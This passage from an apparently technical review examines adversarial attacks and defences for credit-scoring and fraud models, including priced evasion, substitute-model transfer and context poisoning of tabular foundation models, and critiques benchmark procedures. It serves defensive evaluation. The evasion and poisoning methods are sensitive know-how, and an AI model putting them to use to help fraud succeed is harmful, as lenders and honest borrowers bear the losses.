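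On the loan data, the average profit was between $400,000 and $600,000 because the entire loan is counted as gain, which is right only for a borrower who never intends to repay. With gains this large, the cost of changing fields hardly restrains a utility-bounded attacker. Changing every mutable field except income and the credit scores would cost about $4,340, roughly 1% of the average profit.

Kireev and colleagues tried to avoid fields that depend on one another, so their attacks do not have to satisfy constraints like the loan-instalment formula. But the fields an attack can change include one flag for living and working in different regions and another for doing so in different cities. The search could set the first flag without the second, which would describe someone who works in a different region from home but in the same city.

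### Training against priced attacks

The greedy search is too slow for adversarial training, which needs thousands of attacks, so Kireev and colleagues use a version of PGD that projects each step back onto the attacker's budget. For categories, it allows fractional changes at a proportional price. If the cheapest switch costs $2, moving halfway from one category to another costs $1. The allowed set includes every real attack within the budget, plus fractional changes that no real record could contain, so the training is conservative.

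To defend against a utility-bounded attacker, training gives each record a budget of g(x) − τ, or zero if that is negative. With τ = 100, payment A in the example would have a budget of 400, and B and C would have none. A lower τ gives larger budgets and therefore stronger protection. The method needs gradients, so it can harden TabNet but not boosted trees. *Transferable Adversarial Robustness for Categorical Data via Universal Robust Embeddings* (Kireev, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2023) later addressed models other than deep networks.

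A defence is worth having only if it is more accurate than a model with every mutable field blanked out, as with the restricted trees in the tournament. Blanking out these fields lowers accuracy from 75.5% to 68.5% on the card data and from 68.0% to 55.6% on the loan data, where guessing would give about 50%.

Training against a cost-bounded attacker worked well on the card data as long as the attacker spent no more than the bank had assumed. Training with an assumed attacker budget of $30, which is enough to pay for every possible change, reduced accuracy so much that blanking out the fields was the better choice.

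On the loan data, the same training barely helped against a utility-bounded attacker. With a training budget of $4,000, the attacker's profit even rose, probably because $4,000 buys only a small improvement in a credit score, while somebody seeking a $500,000 loan could afford a large one. Utility-bounded training did better. Even when it assumed an attacker who wanted a $1 million profit, it reduced the attack success rate by 40% without affecting accuracy. It also gave some protection against cost-bounded attackers.

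These results assume that the attacker cannot change the gain. When Kireev and colleagues also let the attacker alter the payment amount, utility-bounded training still helped, but models trained for stronger protection were not consistently harder to fool. Card thieves vary the amount, so a bank should include attacks that change it in its tests.

### Are the prices only guesses?

The main objection to this approach is that nobody knows the attacker's costs, which also differ between attackers. A fraud ring that buys cards in bulk may pay less than $20 each, and software that disguises a device costs almost nothing per payment after the initial purchase. Kireev and colleagues acknowledge that their defences depend on good estimates of the attacker's costs, budget and gains.

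Giving every field the same budget still involves a guess about costs. Ben-Tov, Deutch and colleagues (2025) object in *CaFA* that costs set by hand do not carry over from one application to another. Their attack limits every numerical change to the same share of the field's range, one-thirtieth in most tests, and then tries to change as few fields as possible. If ages span 60 years and incomes span 900,000, this rule treats a two-year change in age as equal to a 30,000 change in income. That is less plausible than an estimate of costs based on what a lender checks.

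Kireev and colleagues reply that a defender needs only a lower bound on the attacker's costs. A model that withstands an attacker who pays $5 for a card also withstands one who pays $20. But a bound can be too cautious, because a model built as if every change were free can no longer use the fields an attacker can change.

Attack costs don't always need to be estimated precisely. The 45% success rate on card payments would hold even if changing the device and email domain cost 30 times the estimate, since the two changes would still cost only $9. Fursov and colleagues varied the spending limit on an added purchase, and their results also suggest that some attacks remain cheap under almost any assumption.

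Assuming the wrong cost can be more serious when training a model. *One-Shot Strategic Classification Under Unknown Costs* (Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld, 2023) studies linear models whose users change their data to get a better decision. It proves that, for any two different cost functions of a common type, there are data on which a model that is perfect under one does no better than chance under the other. The proof uses worst-case data, so the result may not apply to an ordinary loan portfolio.

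Their analysis also suggests that a lender needs good price estimates mainly for influential fields that are cheap to change. This is because, if costs add up across fields, an attacker can shift a linear score by at most the budget multiplied by the largest ratio of a field's weight to its price per unit.

Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld recommend training against the worst case in a range of plausible costs, as *Strategic Classification Made Practical* (2021) also proposed. *Robust Strategic Classification under Decision-Dependent Cost Uncertainty* (2026) extends this to costs that depend on the decision rule and reports higher accuracy on 10,000 simulated records. A bank can test in a similar way by repeating each attack at several price levels.

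### What does an attack cost the lender?

In the preprint *Adversarial Robustness in Financial Machine Learning*, independent researcher Baviskar (2025) tries to measure the lender's loss, which can differ from the attacker's profit. Baviskar trained a small neural network on a credit-default dataset that the preprint does not identify. The white-box attacks could change each field by up to 0.05 standard deviations.

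| Measure | No attack | Gradient-sign step | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROC AUC | 0.7350 | 0.6584 | 0.6575 |
| Accuracy | 81.3% | 75.6% | 74.3% |
| Calibration error | 0.045 | 0.065 | 0.081 |
| Expected loss | 15,071 | 15,833 | 15,841 |

Calibration error is the average gap between predicted and actual default rates. Expected loss is the probability of default times the share of the loan lost in a default times the amount owed, summed over all loans. Expected loss rose by 5% under PGD, which Baviskar presents as the attack's economic impact.

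That reading does not fit the formula. An attack on the model's inputs does not change who defaults, so the 5% must come from the model's predictions. Suppose a lender has ten loans of 1,000 and loses half the amount of each loan that defaults. Eight borrowers will repay and two will default, so the true loss is 1,000. The model gives the eight reliable borrowers a default probability of 10% and the other two 40%, for an expected loss of 800. An attack that pushes every prediction in the wrong direction might change these probabilities to 13% and 32%. The expected loss then rises by 5%, to 840, but the true loss is still 1,000.

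If only the two future defaulters cheated, expected loss would fall to 720, so the measure would show an improvement even though dishonest borrowers were succeeding. A better calculation would compare actual losses, less interest earned, on the loans the lender approves before and after the attack.

The attacks may also produce applications that could not exist. Baviskar calls them plausible, but says that enforcing valid ranges and locking immutable fields is optional, and does not list the locked fields. Baviskar also acknowledges that the constraints mostly apply to one field at a time, so nothing keeps an instalment consistent with its loan.

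The evidence for the defence is weak too. Adversarial training raised ROC AUC from about 0.735 to 0.743 without an attack and from 0.658 to 0.666 under PGD, so the attack still lowered it by 0.077. Calibration improved much more, with the error under attack falling from 0.081 to about 0.03.

The preprint's formula for the refusal cut-off is backwards. If missing a default costs ten times as much as refusing a good borrower, the lender should refuse anyone whose default probability exceeds 1/11, or 9%, but the formula gives 91%. Baviskar chose cut-offs by trying many values, so this error may not have affected the results. The results support the conclusion that small white-box changes made one network rank borrowers less well, but they do not measure a lender's losses.

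### Do explanations shift before predictions?

An attack may also change the explanation for a model's decision. SHAP, a common explanation method, divides the difference between a prediction and the average prediction among the fields. If the average default probability is 20% and an applicant's is 35%, SHAP might assign +10 points to income, +8 to open accounts and −3 to length of employment. *SHAP Stability in Credit Risk Management* (2025) points out that US lenders must give reasons for a refusal. A change in these values can therefore matter even if the decision stays the same.

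Baviskar used cosine similarity and rank correlation to compare SHAP values before and after an attack. Cosine similarity is 1 when two lists are proportional, while rank correlation depends only on the order of the fields. If the attack in the example swapped the first two values, the main reason for the refusal would change from income to open accounts. The cosine similarity would still be 0.98, but the rank correlation would be 0.5.

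The preprint reports that both measures fell under attack, but gives no figures. It also claims that explanations often shift before ROC AUC does and could serve as an early warning. Testing this would require SHAP results for a series of increasing budgets. ROC AUC had already fallen to about 0.71 at the smallest budget tested, 0.01, with no published SHAP values for comparison.

In *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks*, Rajhans and Khawarev (2026) report results for computer-security data, not banking or insurance data. A ZOO attack barely affected an XGBoost model's accuracy on phishing data but shifted its SHAP values. To summarise the shift as an index, they divide the average change in SHAP values at each budget by the change at the largest budget, average these ratios and subtract the result from 1. The index was between 0.06 and 0.16 for XGBoost and between 0.14 and 0.29 for a random forest.

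A low index means that most of the shift happened at small budgets, not that the shift was large. If the shift grew in proportion to the budget, the index would be 0.5 however small the shift was. Rajhans and Khawarev mention this limitation, but it still weakens their conclusion that the shifts were substantial.

In theory, a model's explanations and predictions can change independently. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) reviews constructions for a common type of neural network in which a tiny change leaves the prediction nearly the same but greatly alters a gradient-based explanation. *When and How to Fool Explainable Models (and Humans) with Adversarial Examples* (2021) describes attacks that change the output while preserving the explanation, so a lender cannot treat a stable explanation as proof that nobody has tampered with a record.

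Explanations can also vary without an attack. *SHAP Stability in Credit Risk Management* compares the ranking of fields across 100 credit-card default models trained with different random seeds. A lender could use the same comparison as one baseline and the effect of random changes of the same size as the attack as another. A shift in the explanations would be a useful warning only if it were clearly larger than both baselines.

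## Pretrained models for tabular data

A lender normally has to train a credit-scoring model on its own loans before using it. TabPFN and TabICL, often called tabular foundation models, do not need this step. Their developers trained them in advance, mostly on artificial tables, to predict a missing label from labelled examples. The lender gives the model a new application and a few thousand past loans with known outcomes, which are called the context. The model returns a default probability without changing its weights.

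### From examples to a prediction

The model processes the context and the application in one forward pass, or run through the network. It first turns each row into a vector, which includes the label if the row is from the context. A series of attention layers then updates each vector with information from the context. Finally, the model makes its prediction from the application's vector.

In TabPFN, this last step resembles a vote. Biloš, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models*, found that one late layer of its second version, TabPFNv2, gives each context row a weight. A weighted vote over the labels closely tracks the model's probabilities, with a correlation of 0.89. When the team, from the bank Morgan Stanley, made all the weights equal, accuracy fell from 87% to 49%, the same as always guessing the most common class. For a default model, the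 vote is

p = Σ a_j·y_j, with a_j = exp(s_j) / Σ exp(s_i)

s_j is the model's similarity score between the application and context loan j, and y_j is 1 if that loan defaulted and 0 if not. Suppose the context has three loans with scores of 2, 1.5 and 1, and the first two defaulted. Their weights are about 0.51, 0.31 and 0.19, so the predicted default probability is 81%.

TabICL works more like a comparison with class averages. Biloš and colleagues averaged the final vectors of each class and gave every new row the label of the nearest average. This rule was right 85.4% of the time, compared with 86.4% for the model itself.

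An attacker could alter the application (an evasion attack) or the context (a form of poisoning, because the context takes the place of training data). The weights of the released versions are public, so the context is the only part of the model a lender can keep secret.

### Attacks on the application

Djilani, Simonetto and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models*, tested evasion attacks on TabPFNv2 and TabICL. Two of their four datasets are financial (Lending Club loans and HELOC, which contains homeowners' credit histories), and the other two cover phishing and intensive care. They used CAPGD and CAA, the attacks that respect loan arithmetic, with white-box access to the weights and the context, which held up to 10,000 rows. The distance limit was again 0.5.

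The table shows the share of bad Lending Club loans that each model caught.

| Model | Before attack | After CAPGD | After CAA |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFNv2 | 59.7% | 22.4% | 9.0% |
| TabICL | 59.6% | 18.5% | 10.2% |
| XGBoost | 67.9% | not applicable | 10.3% |
| Random forest | 64.6% | not applicable | 27.5% |
| STG | 66.0% | 56.1% | 52.6% |
| RLN, TabNet, TabTransformer and VIME | 67.1–70.2% | 0.2–36.9% | 0.0–5.6% |

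Djilani and colleagues conclude that the pretrained models are significantly more vulnerable than specialised ones, but on these loans they were more vulnerable only than STG and the random forest. They did about as well as XGBoost and better than four of the five networks. The XGBoost result also helps fill the gap left by TabularBench and gives lenders no reason to think boosted trees are safer.

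Before the attack, the pretrained models have lower recall than XGBoost mostly because of their cut-off. The published precision and recall imply that they flag about 36% of loans, while XGBoost flags about 42%. They rank borrowers almost as well as XGBoost, with ROC AUCs of 0.712 and 0.714 compared with 0.721.

On HELOC, CAA reduced recall from 73.5% to 0.3% for TabPFNv2 and from 70.9% to 10.9% for TabICL. The dataset description doesn't specify whether the attacked class is good or bad borrowers, so these figures may not measure what a dishonest applicant could gain.

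Djilani and colleagues compared the attacks with unaltered records but not with random changes of the same size. *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models* included that control in tests on network-intrusion data. At the largest budget on one of its two datasets, random noise fooled TabICL almost as often as an optimised attack did, within one percentage point. A high success rate against TabICL could therefore partly reflect sensitivity to any large change.

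### A substitute that needs no training

An attacker without access to the lender's model can prepare the attack on a substitute. TabPFN is a convenient choice because it needs only labelled loans and no training. To measure how well such attacks transfer, Djilani and colleagues submitted the altered Lending Club loans from each direct attack to all the other models. The next table gives the share of bad loans that each target model still caught, for each model used to prepare the changes.

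| Target | No attack | TabPFNv2 | TabICL | VIME | Target itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 64.6% | 30.8% | 34.8% | 6.5% | 27.5% |
| XGBoost | 67.9% | 32.7% | 36.8% | 10.2% | 10.3% |
| RLN | 68.1% | 24.7% | 32.9% | 7.6% | 0.0% |
| TabNet | 67.5% | 30.4% | 41.5% | 9.3% | 0.3% |
| VIME | 67.1% | 47.5% | 55.5% | 2.8% | 2.8% |
| TabTransformer | 70.2% | 50.2% | 56.1% | 14.1% | 5.6% |
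| STG | 66.0% | 65.0% | 65.0% | 62.1% | 52.6% |

Attacks prepared on TabPFNv2 halved the recall of both tree models but barely affected STG. An attacker with 10,000 labelled loans and no access to a lender's XGBoost model could therefore disguise about half of the bad loans the model would otherwise have caught. The attacker would still need loans similar to the lender's, because both models in this test used the same dataset.

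VIME was a much better substitute, but the comparison is uneven because VIME was trained on about 915,000 loans and its developers searched at length for good settings. An outsider with only 10,000 loans might not be able to train one as strong. The best substitute also depends on the dataset. On the intensive-care data, the two pretrained models were the best substitutes for attacking XGBoost.

The VIME column also shows a weakness in the direct attacks. The random forest caught 27.5% of bad loans under the direct attack but only 6.5% under the one prepared on VIME, even though an attacker with full access should do at least as much damage as one using a substitute. The direct search must have missed many successful changes, and the forest's apparent advantage over XGBoost disappears. The gap is smaller for TabICL, which caught 10.2% under the direct attack and 8.8% under the VIME one.

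If the lender itself uses TabPFNv2, the attacker can download the weights and has to guess the context. Djilani and colleagues tested three levels of knowledge on the Lending Club data:

| Context available to the attacker | TabPFNv2 | TabICL |
|---|---|---|
| A tenth of the lender's context | 46.0% | 43.4% |
| 10,000 loans from the same dataset | 32.6% | 27.9% |
| The exact context | 9.2% | 10.1% |

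Both models caught 59.6% without an attack. Secrecy prevented much of the damage, but an attacker with similar loans still disguised nearly half of the bad ones. Some of these results varied between runs, with a standard deviation of up to 12 percentage points.

### Changing the weights or the context

Djilani and colleagues tested two defences. One, adversarial fine-tuning, changes the model's weights, as ordinary adversarial training does. The lender sets aside part of the context as test applications, attacks them using the rest as context, and adjusts the weights so that the model gives the correct labels. It repeats this with other parts of the context for up to 20 rounds, then uses the new weights with the original context.

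The other defence, adversarial in-context learning, leaves the weights alone and gradually replaces context examples:

1. The lender divides the context into five parts.
2. It attacks selected loans in one part, using the other four as context.
3. It puts the altered loans back into the context with their correct labels.
4. It moves on to the next part, so the attack now faces a context that already contains altered loans.
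5. After all five parts, it divides the context differently and starts again, for up to 20 rounds.

Each attack starts from a loan's original values and stays within a distance of 0.3, so the changes do not accumulate over the rounds. The defence probably works because the context now contains disguised loans that are similar to a disguised application and labelled as bad.

The following figures are recall under CAA on the two financial datasets. The name in brackets is the attack the lender used to prepare the defence.

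| Dataset and model | No defence | Fine-tuning (CAA) | New context (CAPGD) | New context (CAA) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lending Club, TabPFNv2 | 9.0% | 12.0% | 14.7% | 41.2% |
| Lending Club, TabICL | 10.2% | 20.4% | 20.8% | 39.6% |
| HELOC, TabPFNv2 | 0.3% | 0.1% | 7.4% | 35.4% |
| HELOC, TabICL | 10.9% | 7.2% | 10.8% | 40.8% |

Replacing context examples worked far better than fine-tuning, but only with the stronger attack. The fine-tuning used a learning rate of one millionth, which may have been too low to change the weights enough for a fair comparison.

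The new context reduced ROC AUC on clean data only slightly, by at most 0.002 on Lending Club and by 0.010 to 0.013 on HELOC. Preparing it with CAPGD took about two hours for TabPFNv2 on Lending Club, about as long as fine-tuning. A lender would probably have to repeat this work whenever it added new loans, which removes some of the convenience of a model that needs no training.

On Lending Club, TabTransformer and RLN with adversarial training still did better than the pretrained models with the new context, catching over 60% of bad loans under attack. On HELOC, those pretrained models did best, apart from a TabNet that gave every applicant the same label.

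Djilani and colleagues also prove that the replacement procedure converges, but this doesn't guarantee any level of robustness. The proof assumes that each replacement reduces the model's error under attack on average, which is much of what a lender would want proved. The published tests of the defended models use only CAPGD and CAA, the same attacks used to prepare the defences. An obvious further test would be to run the defended models on the loans altered using VIME, since these did more damage to the undefended TabICL than the direct attack did.

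### False rows in the context

If an attacker can write to the table that supplies the context, altering the context takes less effort than altering an application. In the three-loan example, adding a copy of the application labelled "repaid", with a similarity score of 3, would lower the default probability from 81% to 34%.

*Targeted In-Context Poisoning of Tabular Foundation Models* (Alparslan, 2026) tested this attack on newer versions of both models, using 30 datasets. The attacker replaces one to five context rows with exact copies of the target row, each with the wrong label. The context had at most 2,400 rows. The table shows how many originally correct predictions changed on the three financial datasets.

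| Dataset and model | One copy | Two copies | Three copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit, TabICL | 3% | 20% | 90% |
| Credit, TabPFN | 15% | 39% | 73% |
| Card fraud, TabICL | 55% | 93% | 100% |
| Card fraud, TabPFN | 63% | 100% | 100% |
| Polish companies, TabICL | 65% | 98% | 100% |
| Polish companies, TabPFN | 70% | 100% | 100% |

The card-fraud figures come from at most 30 payments, only five of them frauds. With one copy, the figures mostly measure how often a legitimate payment became a suspected fraud. With three copies, every fraud the models had detected passed as legitimate.

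Copies with the correct label changed almost no correct predictions, so the false label caused the damage. The attack changed ROC AUC on other rows by no more than 0.001 on average, so a lender that monitored only overall performance would miss it.

When a single false copy changed TabPFN's prediction, the copy received only 31% of the weight on average, but the combined weight of genuine rows from the wrong class rose from 11% to 45%. The copy influenced the prediction both directly and by making the target look more like those genuine rows.

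One false copy in the training data also affected conventional models, changing 99% of correct predictions by a random forest, 52% by CatBoost (another kind of boosted trees) and 2% by logistic regression. The main difference is that a conventional model has to be retrained before the false row takes effect, while a pretrained model that reads from a live table uses it in the next prediction. The attacker could then delete the row and leave no trace unless the lender logs the context for each decision.

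Alparslan suggests that an attack would be easiest for an employee who both records case outcomes and submits an application. An ordinary borrower cannot write false repayment outcomes into the table. A payment fraudster might be able to add false outcomes indirectly, because missed frauds are recorded as legitimate payments. This would resemble poisoning through retraining, but the attacker would not have to wait for the model to be retrained. None of these experiments tested this.

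Checking the context for exact duplicates of each application found every false row and also flagged 2% of ordinary rows. A slightly altered copy would escape this check, but it is unknown how much of the attack's effect would remain.

Backdoors also work through the context. In the network-intrusion tests of *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models*, ten poisoned rows out of 2,000 gave the attack a success rate of at least 96% against TabPFN-2.5 and TabICL. The trigger set fields to ten standard deviations above the average, which a range check would catch. An attacker who could only choose which genuine, correctly labelled rows entered the context did no systematic harm, even when choosing 20% of them. That test covered only one way of choosing rows, but it suggests a lender should worry more about who can write labels than about who can select past cases.

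### Models pretrained on payment histories

Banks and payment companies have also begun to pretrain models on their own transactions. These models learn from transaction histories, usually by predicting hidden or future transactions, and then need further training for each task. *Temporal Contrastive Transformer for Financial Crime Detection* (2026) describes one arrangement, in which the pretrained network stays fixed and passes its summary of each history to boosted trees, which calculate a risk score.

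*CADENCE* (2026), a study of cash-flow forecasting for business lending, describes two of the largest models. PRAGMA, which has up to a billion parameters, was trained on 24 billion banking events from 26 million users, and Visa's TREASURE was trained on six billion card transactions. *TREASURE* reports a 111% improvement over production systems in detecting abnormal behaviour. Visa's *TransactionGPT* (2025) also detected anomalous transactions better than a production model.

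These results are on clean data, and there seem to be no published attack tests of these models. *Antom 3-in-1 Transformer* comes closest, reporting that the representations in Ant International's payment model distinguish evasion and account nurturing, in which a fraudster builds up a harmless-looking history before using an account. This shows that the model can recognise known kinds of behaviour, but not how it performs when an attacker searches for a history that the model will misjudge.

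Developers can include adversarial training when they build a pretrained model. *Graph-Transformer Fraud Detection with Self-Supervised Pretraining and Conformal Risk Control* (2026) alters amounts, times and text with gradient-sign steps during training and penalises the model if its scores change. It is not known whether this would protect a large payment model against added purchases. PRAGMA's developers adapt the same network to fraud detection, credit scoring and estimating a customer's value, so a purchase that distorts the network's summary of a customer might change several decisions at once.

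## How the test procedure changes the verdict on a fraud model

A model's robustness score depends partly on how the evaluator handles altered records that could not exist. Most of the studies described so far each used one procedure for such records and reported a single result. Zeng and colleagues ran the same attack on the same network under four procedures. On loan data, the number of successful attacks that produced a valid record was about four under one procedure and nearly three thousand under another.

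FraudBench, a benchmark that appeared in August 2026, covers the Lending Club loans and three sets of card payments: IEEE-CIS, Sparkov (simulated payments) and CCFD (real payments with anonymised fields). It uses a random tenth of each dataset, with 60% of these records for training and 20% for testing, and repeats the main experiments with three random seeds. The models are a small neural network, XGBoost, and an ensemble that averages the probabilities from those two and a logistic regression.

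### One attack, four procedures

The main attack is CAPGD, run for ten steps. It may change each numerical field by up to 0.1 standard deviations. *Adversarial Training for Tabular Credit Scoring* (Niewzwaag, Veth and colleagues, 2026) gives standard deviations for 396,030 Lending Club loans, which would put the limit at about $6,200 of yearly income or $840 of loan amount.

The procedures differ in how they treat constraints:

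- A runs the attack without constraints and counts every result.
- B runs the same attack, then checks each altered record and discards the invalid ones.
- C1 repairs the record after every step of the attack.
- C2 does the same and also freezes the fields that the attacker cannot change.

One step of C2 is

x_{t+1} = Π(clip(x_t + m·Δ_t))

Δ_t is the change that the attack proposes. The mask m is 1 for each field the attacker can change and 0 for each frozen field, so multiplying by it cancels any change to a frozen field. The clip function keeps each field within the budget, and Π repairs the record. For loans, Π recalculates the instalment from the amount, rate and term. For payments, it sets the largest number in a one-hot block to 1 and the others to 0. C1 leaves out m, while A and B leave out both m and Π.

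Suppose that an applicant with nine credit accounts, all open, asks for 10,000 over 36 months at 1% a month. One step of the attack might produce these records:

| Field | Original | A and B | C1 | C2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loan amount | 10,000 | 9,500 | 9,500 | 9,500 |
| Instalment | 332.14 | 320.00 | 315.54 | 315.54 |
| Open accounts | 9 | 10 | 10 | 9 |
| All accounts | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Rules broken | none | two | one | none |

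Under B, the evaluator discards the record because the instalment is wrong and the number of open accounts exceeds the total number of accounts. C1 corrects the instalment, but the open accounts still exceed the total. C2 gives a valid record because it doesn't change the account counts, which come from a credit bureau.

Simonetto and colleagues designed CAPGD with a repair step. Zeng and colleagues removed that step for A and B, where they ran the attack without constraints, and restored it for C1, which explains part of the gap between B and C1.

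### From four valid flips to nearly three thousand

Zeng and colleagues call an altered record "feasible-flipped" if the model changes its label and the record satisfies every rule. "Valid flip" is a clearer name, because under C1 the record may still contain changes that the attacker could not make. These are the results for the undefended network, averaged over the three seeds:

| Dataset (clean PR-AUC) | Procedure | PR-AUC under attack | Valid records | Valid flips |
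|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lending Club (0.308) | A | 0.105 | 0.1% | 3.7 |
| | B | 0.306 | 99.8% | 3.7 |
| | C1 | 0.105 | 77.6% | 2,071.0 |
| | C2 | 0.105 | 100% | 2,832.3 |
| IEEE-CIS (0.433) | A | 0.075 | 0% | 0 |
| | B | 0.433 | 100% | 0 |
| | C1 | 0.079 | 45.3% | 93.7 |
| | C2 | 0.412 | 100% | 4.3 |
| Sparkov (0.626) | A | 0.005 | 0% | 0 |
| | B | 0.626 | 100% | 0 |
| | C1 | 0.440 | 100% | 17.0 |
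| | C2 | 0.501 | 100% | 13.0 |

A lender who used procedure B would conclude that the loan network was almost immune to attack. Testing with C2 shows that the same network is highly vulnerable within the same budget. Zeng and colleagues argue that B only measures how many results of an unconstrained attack pass a validity check. It doesn't measure what an attacker who plans for the check would achieve.

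PR-AUC under B equals the clean score on both IEEE-CIS and Sparkov, even though practically none of the altered records were valid. Discarding the invalid records would have left almost nothing to score, so the software most likely puts the original record back whenever the altered one is invalid. In that case, B's PR-AUC mostly measures the model's performance on clean data.

### Why freezing fields had opposite effects

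Freezing fields raised the number of valid flips on the loans from 2,071 to 2,832 but cut it on IEEE-CIS from 94 to 4. Zeng and colleagues attribute this to how much the fields a model relies on overlap with those an attacker can change. Borrowers can influence the loan amount, the term and their stated income, which help to predict default. The IEEE-CIS network seems to rely mainly on fields a card thief cannot change.

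The published figures include the share of flips that were valid, so dividing the number of valid flips by this share gives the total number of flips. On the loans, the total was about 2,829 under C1 and 2,832 under C2, so freezing fields left the attack about as strong as before. The number of valid flips rose because frozen fields can't break a rule, as with the accounts in the example. On IEEE-CIS, the total number of flips fell from about 198 to 4.

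The overlap therefore explains why the attack on loans still worked under the mask, while the rise in valid flips is a by-product of the rules. It makes sense to ask separately whether a record could exist and whether a given attacker could produce it, as Zeng and colleagues recommend.

The four remaining flips on IEEE-CIS are weak evidence that the payment model is safe. With a budget of 0.1, an attack can at most turn a card type of (1, 0, 0) into (0.9, 0.1, 0.1), and the repair then restores the original. Changing a category requires a budget of more than 0.5. C1 and C2 therefore prevent changes to every category they repair, including any that a thief can choose freely. The 30-cent attacks by Kireev and colleagues on the same dataset succeeded by switching whole categories, which this attack cannot do.

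Sparkov has the same problem. Repairing the categories raised its PR-AUC under attack from 0.005 to 0.440, so most of the damage under A came from impossible mixtures of categories. But a real thief can shop somewhere else, and this attack doesn't include that option.

C2 also freezes some fields when it changes a payment, including some counts and similar features that a bank would recalculate. Melo and colleagues avoided this problem by calculating such features from the raw payment.

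The loan result could err in the other direction, by overstating the number of successful attacks. The rules listed in the paper require a valid one-hot block only for the loan's term. If the checker tests no other block, it would accept fractional values in fields such as the loan's purpose, and some of the 2,832 flips would be impossible records. Repeating the test with every block repaired would show whether the count is too high.

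### What share of the test records is that?

The sampling described in the paper gives test sets of about 26,819 loans, 11,811 IEEE-CIS payments and 25,934 Sparkov payments. If the attack covered all of them, the valid flips amount to these shares:

| Dataset | B | C1 | C2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lending Club | 0.01% | 7.7% | 10.6% |
| IEEE-CIS | 0% | 0.8% | 0.04% |
| Sparkov | 0% | 0.07% | 0.05% |

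However, Zeng and colleagues don't state that they attacked every test record, and the PR-AUC on the loans gives some reason to doubt it.

That PR-AUC, 0.105, is about half the 0.20 that a random ranking would score, since 20% of the loans are bad. It is also about as low as a PR-AUC can go. Take ten loans of which two are bad, with both bad loans at the bottom of the ranking. Precision is 1/9 at the first bad loan and 2/10 at the second, so even this worst possible ranking has a PR-AUC of 0.16. Boyd, Santos Costa and colleagues (2012), in *Unachievable Region in Precision-Recall Space and Its Effect on Empirical Evaluation*, derived the minimum for a large dataset with a share π of positives:

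minimum = 1 + (1 − π)·ln(1 − π) / π

For π = 0.20, the minimum is 0.107. The published 0.105 is slightly below this, which would be possible if 19.6% of the scored loans were bad. Either way, the attack must have caused nearly every good loan to be ranked as riskier than nearly every bad one.

For such a reversal, nearly all the bad loans must end up below the network's cut-off, or nearly all the good ones above it. The full test set would contain about 5,360 bad loans. The networks that Simonetto and colleagues tested caught about two-thirds of bad loans, or about 3,600 here. The attack would have had to flip almost all of these, yet it flipped only 2,832 records in total. Either this network caught little more than half of the bad loans before the attack, or the attack covered only part of the test set and the true share of records flipped is higher than 10.6%.

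As in the experiments on transaction histories, the flips go in both directions. The attack uses each loan's true outcome to set the direction, raising the scores of good loans and lowering those of bad ones.

### Which model is the most robust?

To compare the network with XGBoost and the ensemble, Zeng and colleagues used Square Attack, which needs only the model's scores. It tries random changes within the budget and keeps those that do damage. They ran it under procedures A and B, with these PR-AUC results:

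| Dataset | Procedure | Network | XGBoost | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IEEE-CIS | A | 0.109 | 0.037 | 0.063 |
| | B | 0.432 | 0.548 | 0.516 |
| Lending Club | A | 0.121 | 0.179 | 0.139 |
| | B | 0.305 | 0.360 | 0.367 |
| Sparkov | A | 0.003 | 0.109 | 0.074 |
| | B | 0.625 | 0.678 | 0.507 |
| CCFD | A and B | 0.651 | 0.774 | 0.728 |

On IEEE-CIS, the ranking reverses completely, with the network first under procedure A and last under procedure B. On the loan data, XGBoost ranks first under A and the ensemble ranks first under B. Zeng and colleagues conclude that the choice of procedure can change which model a bank selects.

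The reversal is real, but it is not surprising if B restores the original records. B would then mostly rank the models by how well they perform without an attack, while A ranks them by how well they perform under one, and there is no reason to expect the same winner. Under B, the network's scores on these three datasets are within 0.003 of its scores on clean data. On IEEE-CIS, a random ranking would have a PR-AUC of 0.035, so a bank would have little use for any of the three models under A.

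Counting changed labels can also give a different winner from PR-AUC. On the loans, the attack changed 290 labels for XGBoost and 2,797 for the network, so XGBoost looks almost ten times as robust by that count. But its PR-AUC under attack was 0.179, below the chance level of 0.20. The attack moved few borrowers across the cut-off but ruined XGBoost's ranking of them, which would matter to a lender that sets interest rates by score.

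CCFD's fields are anonymised, so there are no rules to check, and A and B give the same result. Its test set contains only about ten frauds, and XGBoost's score of 0.774 has a standard deviation of 0.223 over the three seeds. A second attack, HopSkipJump, reduced that score to 0.002, no better than chance. HopSkipJump starts from a record that the model misclassifies and moves it towards the original, so it can succeed with very large changes. The paper doesn't specify whether these results stayed within the budget of 0.1. Until that is known, neither 0.774 nor 0.002 is a good estimate of how robust XGBoost is on this dataset.

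### Boosted trees without the recommended test

Zeng and colleagues recommend building the constraints into the attack, but XGBoost is the only model they did not test this way. CAPGD needs gradients, which XGBoost does not provide, and they ran Square Attack only under procedures A and B. The benchmark therefore does not show how the model a bank is most likely to use would perform under the recommended procedure.

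Djilani and colleagues' constrained search on XGBoost showed that the test is possible. More recently, in *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models*, Silva, Maia and colleagues (2026) compared constrained and unconstrained black-box attacks on the boosted-tree model CatBoost, using network traffic data with two numerical and two categorical fields. They rate a model from 0 to 100 by subtracting the average of three measures of attack success from 100. They discount two of these measures when the altered records are unrealistic.

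CatBoost scored 73 ("robust" on the scale) against the strongest unconstrained attacks and 13 ("not robust") against the strongest constrained ones. The unconstrained HopSkipJump attack changed 82% of the model's predictions, but it put values as high as 247,739 into columns that should hold 0 or 1. The constrained version changed 43% using only valid categories.

The gap between 73 and 13 exaggerates the effect of the constraints, because the constrained group included an extra attack, A2PM, which alone changed 89% of the predictions. Without A2PM, the published figures give a worst-case score of about 56. This is still below 73, so the evaluator would still have been too optimistic, but by less. The constraints in this test also cover only whole numbers and valid categories, and include nothing like the loan formula.

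### Three defences and one suspicious gain

Zeng and colleagues tested their defences under C2, except on CCFD, where they used A. The table shows PR-AUC under attack.

| Dataset | No defence | Adversarial training | Clipping | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCFD | 0.598 | 0.580 | 0.572 | 0.794 |
| IEEE-CIS | 0.412 | 0.453 | 0.367 | 0.030 |
| Lending Club | 0.105 | 0.316 | 0.105 | 0.108 |
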